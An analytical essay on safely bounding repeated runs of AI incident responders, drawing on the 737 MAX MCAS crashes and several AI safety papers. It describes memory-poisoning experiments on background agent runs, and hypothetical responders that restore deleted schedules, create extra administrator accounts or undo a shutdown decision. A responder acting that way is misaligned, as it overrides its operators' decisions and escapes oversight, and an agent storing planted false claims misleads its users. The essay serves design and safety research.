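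For more than five of those minutes the captain undid most of each movement. He then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short. When the first command in this table began, the stabiliser was at 5.4 on the trim scale, where one unit is roughly a degree.

| Time (UTC) | Automatic nose-down movement | First officer's correction | Lowest position recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
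| 23:31:00 | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.4 |
| 23:31:15 | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.9 |
| 23:31:27 | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 23:31:43 | 4 seconds | 2 seconds | 0.3 |
| 23:31:53 | Until the recording ended a second later | None | |

By the end, the first officer was pulling on the column with 103 pounds (47 kg) of force, above the 75 pounds that regulations allow. All 189 people on board died.

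The 26 commands in KNKT's timeline add up to about two minutes of movement. At MCAS's speed of 0.27° per second, that is roughly 32°, or nearly eight times the stabiliser's full nose-down range of 4.2°. This much movement was possible only because the pilots kept moving the stabiliser back. If each activation moves it by $a$ degrees and the pilots reverse $p$ degrees, then after $n$ cycles it is $n(a-p)$ degrees from where it started. If the pilots fall half a degree short each time, they use up the 4.2° in nine cycles, and if they fall two degrees short, they use it up in three.

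Each time the pilots used the switches to correct the plane, they also reset MCAS, which allowed it to activate again. KNKT points out that they could have stopped resetting it by leaving the switches alone, but they could not have known this because Boeing had left MCAS out of their manual.

Far fewer activations can cause a crash. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after a similar sensor fault, killing 157 people. The flight recorder captured only four automatic nose-down commands.

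### How the limit on each movement hid the danger

According to KNKT, Boeing's engineers and test pilots discussed repeated activation during development and judged it no worse than a single activation, because they assumed that the pilots would undo each movement. A designer who checks only the limit on each run also assumes that something restores the starting position before the next run begins.

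The simulator tests were also too mild. KNKT found that Boeing had tested an unwanted movement of 0.6° but not one of 2.5°. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the US accident investigation agency NTSB, adds that the tests moved the stabiliser without simulating the sensor fault that caused the movement. A false sensor reading also shakes the captain's control column and produces warnings about speed and altitude, so the crews of the real flights had much more to deal with than the test pilots.

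Pilots could have stopped MCAS with the existing procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which is to turn off its electric motor. But in a runaway the stabiliser normally moves continuously, while MCAS moved it for a few seconds, stopped when a pilot pressed the switch, and then left it still for five seconds. KNKT concluded that this didn't look like a typical runaway. On the aircraft's previous flight, a different crew took 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to turn off the motor.

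An engineer who reads the payment service's log one run at a time could miss the problem in the same way. Each of the 24 entries shows a responder adding 10% to capacity, which it is allowed to do.

MCAS's rule was simple enough that anyone who knew it could have found the danger by multiplying, since two movements of 2.5° exceed the 4.2° available, but the hazard assessment did not include that calculation. The rule was simple partly because it lacked protections. It did not use the second sensor, and it moved the stabiliser by a set amount regardless of its current position. I therefore count the 737 MAX as evidence that simple triggers are easy to check, and that checking one activation isn't enough.

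AI responders differ from MCAS in several ways. MCAS made the same kind of movement every time, while an AI responder that can see what earlier runs did may detect that extra servers haven't helped and call an engineer. Because its actions can vary, nobody can calculate the total effect of 24 runs by multiplying, except for quantities that have a fixed limit per run. The pilots had seconds to respond to each movement, while a payment company usually has minutes or hours, provided that someone is told. However, a bill for rented servers has no built-in limit like the stabiliser's mechanical stop.

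### Responders that set off their own alarms

A responder can also cause the next alarm, although the responders had nothing to do with the bank's failure. Restarting servers one by one can make payments fail, and so can adding servers. Each new server opens connections to the shared database, which starts to refuse connections when it has too many. More payments then fail, and the next responder adds more servers.

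If every run multiplies the error rate by a factor $r$, the rate after $n$ runs is

$$e_n = e_0\, r^n .$$

If each run halves an initial error rate of 8%, the rate falls below 0.1% after seven runs. If each run multiplies it by 1.2, the rate reaches about 50% after ten. The alert rule fires in both cases, so the dispatcher can't use it to determine whether the responders are helping. The dispatcher can determine this by storing the error rate before and after each run, and it could call an engineer after two runs without an improvement. However, some good repairs raise the error rate at first, so the dispatcher has to wait for the rate to settle before comparing.

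Two responders can also keep undoing each other's work. Suppose one keeps the payment service fast by adding two servers whenever the servers are more than 70% busy, and the other saves money by removing two whenever they are less than 65% busy. If traffic would fully occupy 7.2 servers, ten servers are 72% busy, so the first responder adds two. Twelve servers are 60% busy, so the second removes two. If each run takes 30 minutes, a full cycle takes an hour, and the pair can repeat it 24 times a day.

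Both responders follow their instructions, and 11 servers would satisfy both. The cycle continues because one run changes the figure by 12 percentage points, while the two limits are only five points apart. Lowering the second limit to 55% would end the cycle.

A cap on the number of servers would never stop this pair, because they always return to ten. Net change was also misleading on Lion Air 610. After the final flap retraction, while the captain was flying, MCAS moved the stabiliser by a total of about 26°, but his corrections kept it within about a unit of its earlier position for most of that time. A cumulative limit therefore has to count the total change the responders make as well as the system's final state.

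The bank failure shows a third cause of repeated runs, a rule that fires for as long as a condition lasts. Such a rule protects against lost signals, but it keeps starting the responders if they can't remove the condition. The false sensor reading kept triggering MCAS in the same way, because moving the stabiliser could not correct the sensor.

### What one run leaves for the next

A responder with no memory of earlier runs still inherits whatever they changed. Suppose the bank is slow to answer, and a responder doubles how long the payment service waits for a reply, from five seconds to ten. If the next nine runs also double it, the service ends up waiting 85 minutes. MCAS didn't count its earlier activations either, but the stabiliser stayed where the last activation and the pilots had left it.

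Notes and memory files can change how the next run reasons. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, measured this with OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at intervals to work through a checklist. These background runs, called "heartbeats" in OpenClaw, are full runs of the AI model, not signals that a component is working. By default, a heartbeat runs in the same session as the user's conversation, so whatever the agent reads in the background enters the context, the text the model works from when it next answers the user. The user normally doesn't see this background work.

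The researchers built a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and planted nine misleading posts. Some recommended software versions with known security holes, some promoted risky financial products, and some cited academic papers that didn't exist. None contained instructions to the agents. Five agents with different personalities, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, read the posts during heartbeat runs and later received a related question from the user.

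When a post appeared to come from a moderator and all the comments agreed with it, the most easily misled personality gave a misleading answer in the same session 61% of the time, compared with 17% for the sceptical one. Agreement among the comments mattered more than the moderator's status, which is worrying because an attacker can create extra accounts to agree with a post.

In a second experiment, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned, ended the session, and asked the question in a new one. The agents saved the false claim 40% of the time when politely asked to save the day's lessons, and 91% of the time when explicitly asked to review the session and store useful findings. After the explicit request, 76% of the answers in the new session were misleading. Letting the agent search the web reduced that to 42%.

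A third experiment was closer to normal use, with one misleading post among 20. After the explicit request, the agents saved the false claim 29% of the time and gave misleading answers 18% of the time. So the effect is much weaker when the agent has plenty of other material to read.

When the user didn't ask to save anything, no false claim reached a new session in either experiment. There were 45 combinations of agent and post (five agents, nine posts), so the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. This is still the most encouraging result for bounded runs, because it suggests that ending a session stops the influence if nothing has been written down. Zhang and his co-authors also suggest giving heartbeat runs a separate context, but they didn't test it.

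All of this concerns one small model and a January 2026 version of OpenClaw. Its developers later proposed deleting from the session's record any heartbeat runs that found nothing to report, which would fix part of the problem. The rest remains in any system that lets runs write notes, because the notes can affect later runs after a time limit has ended the run that wrote them. For example, the payment service's responder reads error messages, and customers can influence the wording of some of them. If the responder copies a false explanation into its notes, every later responder may start from that explanation with no indication of where it came from.

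### Cumulative limits

The repairs to MCAS show what it takes to limit the total effect of repeated responses. According to FAA (2020), the US aviation regulator's summary of its review, Boeing changed the software so that MCAS can activate only once each time the sensors detect a high angle. Using the trim switches no longer resets it. If the pilots interrupt the movement, MCAS may then continue, but the total movement can't exceed the limit for one activation. The angle has to fall well below the threshold before MCAS can activate again.

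Boeing also made MCAS stop if the stabiliser passes a point beyond which the pilots might not have enough control using the column alone. This position limit applies regardless of how many times MCAS has activated or why. It protects the pilots' ability to recover, much as Simplex keeps an aircraft within the range that its simple controller can handle.

For the payment service, the equivalent is a maximum number of servers. This is the easiest cumulative limit to enforce, because it only requires comparing the current number of servers with a fixed one, without storing any history. But somebody has to choose the maximum and raise it as the business grows. If the maximum is 15 servers and a holiday sale needs 20, the responder can't go past 15.

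Some harm doesn't show in a service's current state, so tracking it requires a counter. If the responder may refund up to $1,000 per run, the current state doesn't show how much it has refunded this month. The same is true of deleted records and of the pair of responders that kept adding and removing servers. The counter has to run over some period, and a daily limit has the same weakness as a per-run limit, because changes within the limit can still add up. A limit of 30% growth per day allows capacity to multiply by about 2,600 in 30 days.

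Allowances can also run out before a real breakdown. If the dispatcher permits six runs a day and false alarms use all six by noon, a breakdown at three o'clock gets no responder. Someone could disable the responders on purpose by submitting enough invalid payments to set off the alarm six times. When the allowance is gone, the dispatcher should call an engineer instead of silently ignoring the alarm.

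### Cooling-off periods and latches

A cooling-off period after each run gives an old alarm time to clear, but it only slows repetition. With ten minutes between 30-minute runs, the dispatcher can still start 36 runs a day. If each run raises capacity by 10%, that is enough to multiply capacity by 31. MCAS had a five-second cooling-off period and still activated 26 times. Boeing removed that wait when it limited MCAS to one activation per event.

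Doubling the wait each time works better. If the waits are 10, 20, 40 minutes and so on, only seven runs fit into 24 hours, and capacity no more than doubles. But the wait after the seventh run is almost 11 hours, so if the bank recovers and leaves behind a fault that a responder could fix, it may not get fixed until the next day.

A latch stops the responders until a person resets it. The switches that cut off the stabiliser's motor worked this way on the flight before Lion Air 610. The captain turned the motor off, and when he later turned it back on, the nose-down movements returned almost immediately. He turned it off again, the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand, and the aircraft landed safely.

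The reset has to be a deliberate act with no other purpose. In the original MCAS, a pilot who used the trim switches to correct the aircraft also unknowingly reset the software. A payment company would repeat that mistake if its latch opened whenever an engineer restarted a server, because an engineer restarting a server to undo the responders' work would also start the responders again.

A latch also brings back the delay that automation was supposed to remove. If it closes at three in the morning and the engineer takes an hour to respond, a total outage would exceed the 43 minutes of downtime that the service's monthly target allows. Latching only the responder's power to change things could reduce the delay, because the responder could still read logs and prepare a diagnosis for the engineer. If the latch closes often, people may also get used to resetting it without finding out why it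 closed, and it would then do little more than pause the responder for irregular periods.

### Fresh state for each run

Starting every responder without notes from earlier runs keeps false explanations and vague standing instructions from carrying over, but it also removes information that could stop a useless series of responses. In the bank example, a responder with a record of the previous five increases would have good reason not to make a sixth.

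The Lion Air flights show how dangerous missing information can be. After landing, the captain of the earlier flight reported that the speed and altitude readings had disagreed. He didn't report that his control column had shaken throughout the flight, or that he had switched off the stabiliser's motor. The next crew faced the same fault without knowing that switching off the motor had worked.

As a compromise, the dispatcher can keep a short record in a fixed form, with the time of each run, the actions the responder took, and the error rate before and after. The next responder can read the record, but no responder can write in it. The fixed form leaves no room for an instruction like "do whatever the database needs", but the record can still show that five increases in capacity did not lower the error rate. Because it leaves out explanations, each responder has to work out the cause again.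 That wastes some time but gives a later responder a chance to correct an earlier one's mistake.

### The dispatcher has more to remember

The standing component has to keep all these limits, just as it has to keep the count for a chain of runs, and it gets more complicated as a result. The payment service's dispatcher had 32 cases, with three yes/no inputs and four states. Now suppose it also counts zero to three runs per incident, and takes three more yes/no inputs: whether capacity has reached its maximum, whether the last run reduced errors, and whether an engineer has pressed the reset button. That makes

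$$32 \times 4 \times 2^3 = 1{,}024$$

cases. A computer can still test them all in about a second, but they no longer fit on a page that an engineer can read through.

Defining the new entries is harder. To count runs per incident, the dispatcher needs a rule for when an incident is over. If it resets the count as soon as errors stop, a service that fails for five minutes out of every ten gets a new allowance of runs with each failure. If it waits for a full day without errors, an unrelated breakdown later that day may get no responder. The new MCAS needs a similar rule, so its software resets only after the angle falls well below the threshold.

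The count also has to survive a crash. If the dispatcher restarts with the count at zero, every crash gives the responders a new allowance. If it assumes they have used up their allowance, a crash during a breakdown leaves the service without help until an engineer arrives. The second choice is safer if the responders can do lasting damage, such as deleting records, and the first may be better if they can only restart servers.

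To enforce limits on actions, the permission check on each action must also keep a running total across runs, because the dispatcher records that it has started six responders but not how many servers they added or how much money they refunded. This means the standing component has work to do during runs as well as between them.

Better measurements add complexity too. The new MCAS compares both sensors and doesn't act if they differ by more than 5.5°. That would have prevented its activations on Lion Air 610, where the sensors differed by about 21°. Boeing had to choose a threshold large enough to allow for normal differences between the two sides of the aircraft. Switching MCAS off when the sensors disagree is acceptable because the aircraft rarely needs it in normal flight. The payment service's alarm can't switch off when two error counters disagree, so its designer has to decide which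 counter it should rely on, or have it call someone.

Each of the aircraft's two flight control computers can now also detect and shut down faulty stabiliser commands. The FAA spent more than 22 months and 60,000 staff hours reviewing the whole set of changes. Much of that time went on displays, wiring, procedures and pilot training, so reviewing a counter and a second sensor alone would have taken less. Still, the new rule can't be explained in one sentence, as the original could.

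## Does the whole system have an open-ended goal of its own?

A cumulative limit treats all the runs as one activity, and a critic can similarly argue that the system as a whole still has an open-ended goal. No responder has the task of keeping the payment service up for years, and the alert rule only compares two numbers, but together they do keep it up for years. They satisfy the formula for reactive maintenance as well as one permanent agent would. Even if the company replaces the AI model or erases its notes, the error rate still comes back down after each breakdown.

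*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) defines a system's "functional agency" by its ability to take actions towards a goal, model their outcomes, and adapt when the link between actions and outcomes changes. This definition supports the critic. A system can have a lot of this ability because of how its parts interact, even if each part is much simpler. In the payment service, the responder does the modelling and adapting, and the alert rule makes sure both happen again next year.

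This seems right as a description of behaviour. But people worry about open-ended goals because an agent pursuing one might protect itself and gather resources, and a system can keep a condition true for years without doing either. So it also matters whether any part of the system acts to keep the system running.

### Drexler's answer: tropisms without a will

Drexler anticipated the objection and denied that a collection of services is automatically one agent. In economics, a rational agent acts as though it were maximising a single measure of value, its utility. Economists have no standard way to add up the utilities of several agents, and several rational agents can together produce an outcome that they all like less than some alternative. For example, the two responders kept adding and removing the same two servers, but a single agent with both of their aims would have settled on 11 servers.

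This reply works better for an economy than for upkeep. Services in an economy compete and criticise each other, but the payment company chose its sensor, rule, dispatcher and responder to maintain one condition, which leaves much less room for conflict among them.

Drexler's other reply fits upkeep better. A tropism is a plant's tendency to grow towards or away from something, such as light. Drexler uses the word for tendencies that arise in a whole system from local incentives, without anyone planning them. For example, software tends to survive if it is useful and doesn't disrupt its own operation, security services protect it from tampering, and it gets more resources if customers pay for it. The global economy already shows these tendencies. He says it may be useful to think of the economy as having a "will", but that this doesn't make it equivalent to an agent with a will. He also considers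 it circular to argue that a diffuse system would turn itself into an agent to pursue such goals, because the argument already assumes an agent.

Tropisms can still do harm. During the bank failure, the payment service grew to 9.8 times its original capacity, although no part of it had the goal of adding servers. Whether growth comes from a tropism or a goal matters mainly for the remedy. A fixed limit on the number of servers completely stops growth like the payment service's, but an agent with the goal of gaining computing power might look for a way around the limit.

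Drexler considers the question open. He writes that the unintended emergence of troublesome agents "must be a real concern", because evolution produced powerful agents from much simpler ancestors. He sees no clear boundary between agents and non-agents, and asks for research on designs that stay stable and on the kinds of system that might start to act like agents. After GPT-4 appeared, he restated his view that a system of services need not be one agent. But he found language models far from reassuring on this point, because they can easily play the part of a dangerous agent.

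*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes dangerous capabilities that a group has but its members lack from dangerous goals that appear only in the group. The payment service has a group capability, since neither the alert rule nor a single run could keep the service up for a year. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists "emergent collective agency" among the risks of deploying AI agents, and says it is more pressing in open environments partly because agents are persistently present. Responders that stop after 30 minutes are less persistent, though their notes can restore some of that persistence.

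### Ngo's objection: someone has to run the services

Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, a blog post that followed several conversations with Drexler, expects a system of services to be "much more like an agent optimising for an open-ended goal" than Drexler claims. One reason is that companies will want to remove people who slow the services down. If a chief executive can't improve on the strategy one AI system devises or the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep them. It may then combine the systems and give them a goal such as maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

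The other reason is that an AI overseer that combines services and assigns them to new tasks needs a broad understanding of the world. It would probably also need to work for arbitrarily long periods to carry out and monitor complex plans. Ngo guesses that Drexler would split the overseer into bounded services too. If so, they disagree about whether the split version could compete. Ngo thinks powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into something as good as a unified agent.

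The payment service doesn't yet have this problem, because its dispatcher has only 1,024 cases and handling them requires no understanding of the world. Suppose, though, that the company has 500 services and wants an AI system to set their alert limits, choose their responders and divide a shared budget. That job has no natural end, and doing it well requires judgement about the whole business. Ngo's objection is strongest against a system like that, and a company that finds 500 sets of rules tedious to maintain would be tempted to build one. Even so, Ngo thinks a superintelligent system of services would be significantly less likely to cause an existential catastrophe than a unified agent.

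### A test for agents

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world in a different way. This test doesn't depend on how complicated a system looks. A rock may happen to be the perfect size to block a pipe, but it isn't an agent because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

Their worked example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, and on the icy floor it goes where it intended with probability $p = 0.75$ and slides the other way otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

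$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7.$$

Now suppose the ice gets worse and $p$ falls to 0.25. Choosing right gives only a 30% chance, so a mouse that has learned about the change will choose left. A clockwork mouse that always goes right would do equally well on the original ice, but it wouldn't switch.

Suppose a software update causes every server restart to raise the error rate. The alert rule keeps firing as before. A capable responder would see the errors rise, stop restarting servers and try something else, so it passes the test during its half hour. The combination of rule and responder also passes, because its behaviour changes too. The critic is therefore right that the whole system can count as an agent with respect to the error rate.

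Kenton and colleagues point out that the answer depends on which variables the modeller includes and how finely the modeller divides the system. A modeller can accurately diagram the separate parts as a fixed rule and a series of short-lived agents, or use a coarser diagram that accurately shows one agent that lasts for years.

### Deleting the schedule entry

A more specific version of the test can show whether a system acts to keep itself going. Suppose an engineer deletes the schedule entry that runs the alert rule every minute. The engineer also changes the dispatcher so that restoring the entry would have no effect, and anything that might react has this information.

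| What might react | The entry is gone | The entry is gone and restoring it would do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain scheduler | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Program that copies back saved settings every night | Restores the entry | Restores the entry |
| Responder that aims only to finish its current repair | Finishes and stops | Finishes and stops |
| Responder that can edit the schedule and aims for later runs | Restores the entry | Looks for another way to start later runs, or gives up |

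The nightly copying program also restores the entry, so restoring it doesn't show that a system has a goal of continuing. The second situation distinguishes the two, because the copying program does the same thing whether or not its action has any effect, while a responder that aims for later runs changes its behaviour. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test in this way because an experimenter can tell them about the change in ordinary language. Language models are easy to test for the same reason.

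We would have to test a real responder to know how it would behave. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* rarely used their scheduler to pursue goals of their own, which is mildly encouraging, but the study didn't test what would happen if someone deleted a schedule.

A responder could also restore the entry because the company has told it to keep the servers' settings in order, and a missing entry looks like a fault. Two such responders could restore each other's entries, so that an engineer who deleted only one would find it back the next day. Neither responder would need to care about its own survival, but the system would resist being switched off. This is a self-preservation tropism in Drexler's sense, and a more troublesome one than being useful to customers. The company can prevent it by keeping the schedule where no responder can write to it. Recording deliberate deletions also helps keep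 a responder from reporting them as faults every night.

### When simple parts can add up to an agent

A group can have a goal that none of its members has. Reinforcement learning, which trains AI systems with rewards, sometimes uses two parts called an actor and a critic. The critic estimates how much reward each action will bring, and the actor picks the action the critic rates highest. Neither part is trying to get the real reward, but together they behave as though they were. Kenton and colleagues suggested that a less detailed diagram, which shows the pair as a single reward-seeking agent, is also accurate. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) proved this for a simple case with one decision.

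Conversely, they proved that if none of the parts of a supposed agent changes its behaviour in response to changes elsewhere, then the group isn't an agent in any interesting sense. The theorem requires that the description of the whole keep all the information about the group's inputs, and that every change in that description correspond to a possible change in the parts.

In the payment service, a designer can't accidentally create an agent by adding more fixed alert rules, provided that these conditions hold and nothing adjusts the rules. The system may still behave badly, but it won't adapt its behaviour to get around a change. The theorem doesn't rule out an agent once the system includes a responder that adapts. It therefore gives the designer a reason to look for group goals among the responders and whatever sets the limits, rather than in the number of rules. Jørgensen and colleagues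 say that a theory predicting when collective agency will emerge is still future work.

How a group combines its members' decisions can matter as much as the members themselves. In a simulation by Jørgensen and colleagues, 1,000 citizens in five countries voted on pollution levels. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences and tested how well they could predict the results by treating each country as a single agent. When the median vote decided, the error was 89% lower than a baseline that predicted no change. When one of the same citizens was chosen at random to decide for each country, the error was 9% higher than the baseline, partly because a random choice is hard to predict.

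### How short runs could teach a long goal

A responder might come to aim for later runs even if its developers reward it only for the current one. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how this can happen in very small systems. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that a learning system causes in the data it later receives. For example, a news site may score its recommendation program on how well it predicts readers' clicks. The program can improve its score by predicting better or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict. In the paper's terms, an incentive to cause such a shift is hidden if the program doesn't act on it.

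One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. The table gives the learner's reward in each round.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |

Defecting always gains half a point now and costs a whole point in the next round. The learner was trained to count only the present reward, so it should defect. With ordinary training, it almost always did.

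They then added population-based training, a common method at the time for tuning learning systems. It trains many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. The rewards stayed the same, and selection depended only on the reward in the last round of each interval. But the learners now often cooperated, especially in large populations. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round and one that always defects gets −0.5, so selection copies the cooperators even though each learner's own training pushes it towards defecting.

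Shortening the interval to a single round didn't prevent this. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, so it is already receiving the benefit when its reward is measured for selection. One kind of learner failed some tests even without selection between learners, apparently because of the same correlation.

The proposed remedy was to keep moving learners between copies of the game. When a consistent cooperator and a consistent defector swap places, the cooperator inherits a defection and gets −1, while the defector inherits a cooperative move and gets 0.5, so selection now favours defecting. Swapping brought cooperation close to its ordinary level in most versions of the test, though with ten learners and one-round intervals cooperation sometimes remained as high as 20%. Swapping didn't work in a more complicated simulation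 of a news site, where selection made the program's predictions more accurate, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster.

The learner in the dilemma was a single adjustable number, so it couldn't plan. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about how a modern AI model would behave, but good evidence that selection can produce behaviour that benefits the future even when the learner has no foresight. So limiting a responder's reward to its own 30 minutes is not enough to rule out such behaviour if something else selects responders over a longer period.

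Developers now sometimes reward language agents across several attempts on purpose. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (2025) trains an agent on series of $N$ attempts, or episodes, so that it explores in early ones and uses what it learned in later ones. The value of an action at time $t$ in episode $n$ is

$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma^{\,m-n} g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the reward still to come in the current episode, $g_0^{(m)}$ is the whole reward from a later one, and $\gamma$ sets how much later episodes count. With $\gamma = 0$, only the current episode matters. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and a long series of equally rewarding episodes, the later ones together count for up to nine times as much as one whole episode. The method also trains the agent to write reflections that will help it in the next attempt.

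This doesn't give the agent a reason to extend the series, because $N$ is fixed. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in which the agent keeps the full record of earlier attempts but the environment resets each time. In upkeep, however, one responder's changes are still there for the next, and a responder that can edit the schedule can affect how many runs there will be. The same training would then reward it for ensuring that later runs happen.

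### Selecting responders on months of uptime

Suppose an AI company compares two versions of a responder on thousands of payment services and keeps the version whose services had more uptime over three months. Both versions repair breakdowns equally fast at first, but one also uses spare minutes to prepare for the next breakdown. It may repair the memory leak that caused the errors, or it may create an extra administrator account so that the next run can work faster. Either action improves uptime, so the comparison favours it, even though no run was rewarded for anything that happened after it ended.

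The risk is greater for a large provider than for a single customer. A service with four serious breakdowns a year has about one every three months, too few to show which of two versions works better. A provider with 10,000 such services has about 10,000 breakdowns in the same period, enough to detect small advantages, including ones nobody intended to reward.

The provider could use the swapping method, rotating the versions between services so that each usually inherits the other's work. The extra account would then help both versions equally, or neither if only its creator knew how to use it. But a repaired memory leak would also help both equally, so the provider would stop rewarding the lasting repairs that customers want. It would have to reward those separately, for example by having engineers check whether a repair removed the cause and left nothing behind that it shouldn't have.

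### Who holds the standing goal?

If the schedule is only a clock, someone must want the condition kept. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermostat. If someone rewires the heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat won't adapt, so it isn't an agent by itself. But its designers would probably have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

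In the payment service, the company holds the standing goal, just as the aircraft operator Amy kept the goal of a reliable aircraft after hiring a manufacturer for each servicing. The goal is still open-ended, since a company may want to take payments forever and will usually resist being closed down. But its staff can change or abandon the goal for reasons that no error counter measures, such as a court order or the discovery that criminals are using the service.

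If nobody reviews the schedule, that ability is lost, and the result depends on why nobody reviews it. If the cause is neglect, the company may be left with only the thermostat. The rule keeps running after its purpose has gone, but nothing prevents an engineer who finds the entry from deleting it. The company may instead have handed the reviews to an AI overseer of the kind Ngo describes. The overseer can adapt the schedule to new circumstances, so the standing goal now belongs to an AI system that can plan.

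Suppose the company decides to stop taking payments on Friday, and an engineer switches off the servers. If customers are still trying to pay, the neglected alert rule detects a total outage and starts a responder, which switches the servers back on. The system has undone the company's decision without any wish to survive. The engineer can avoid this by turning off the alert rule before the servers, but only if someone remembers that the rule exists.

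An AI overseer could do better, since it can read the announcement and turn off the trigger. But if its developers scored it on uptime over the year, closing the service on Friday would lower its score. It would then have the incentive that the company split up the work to avoid, and all year to act on it.
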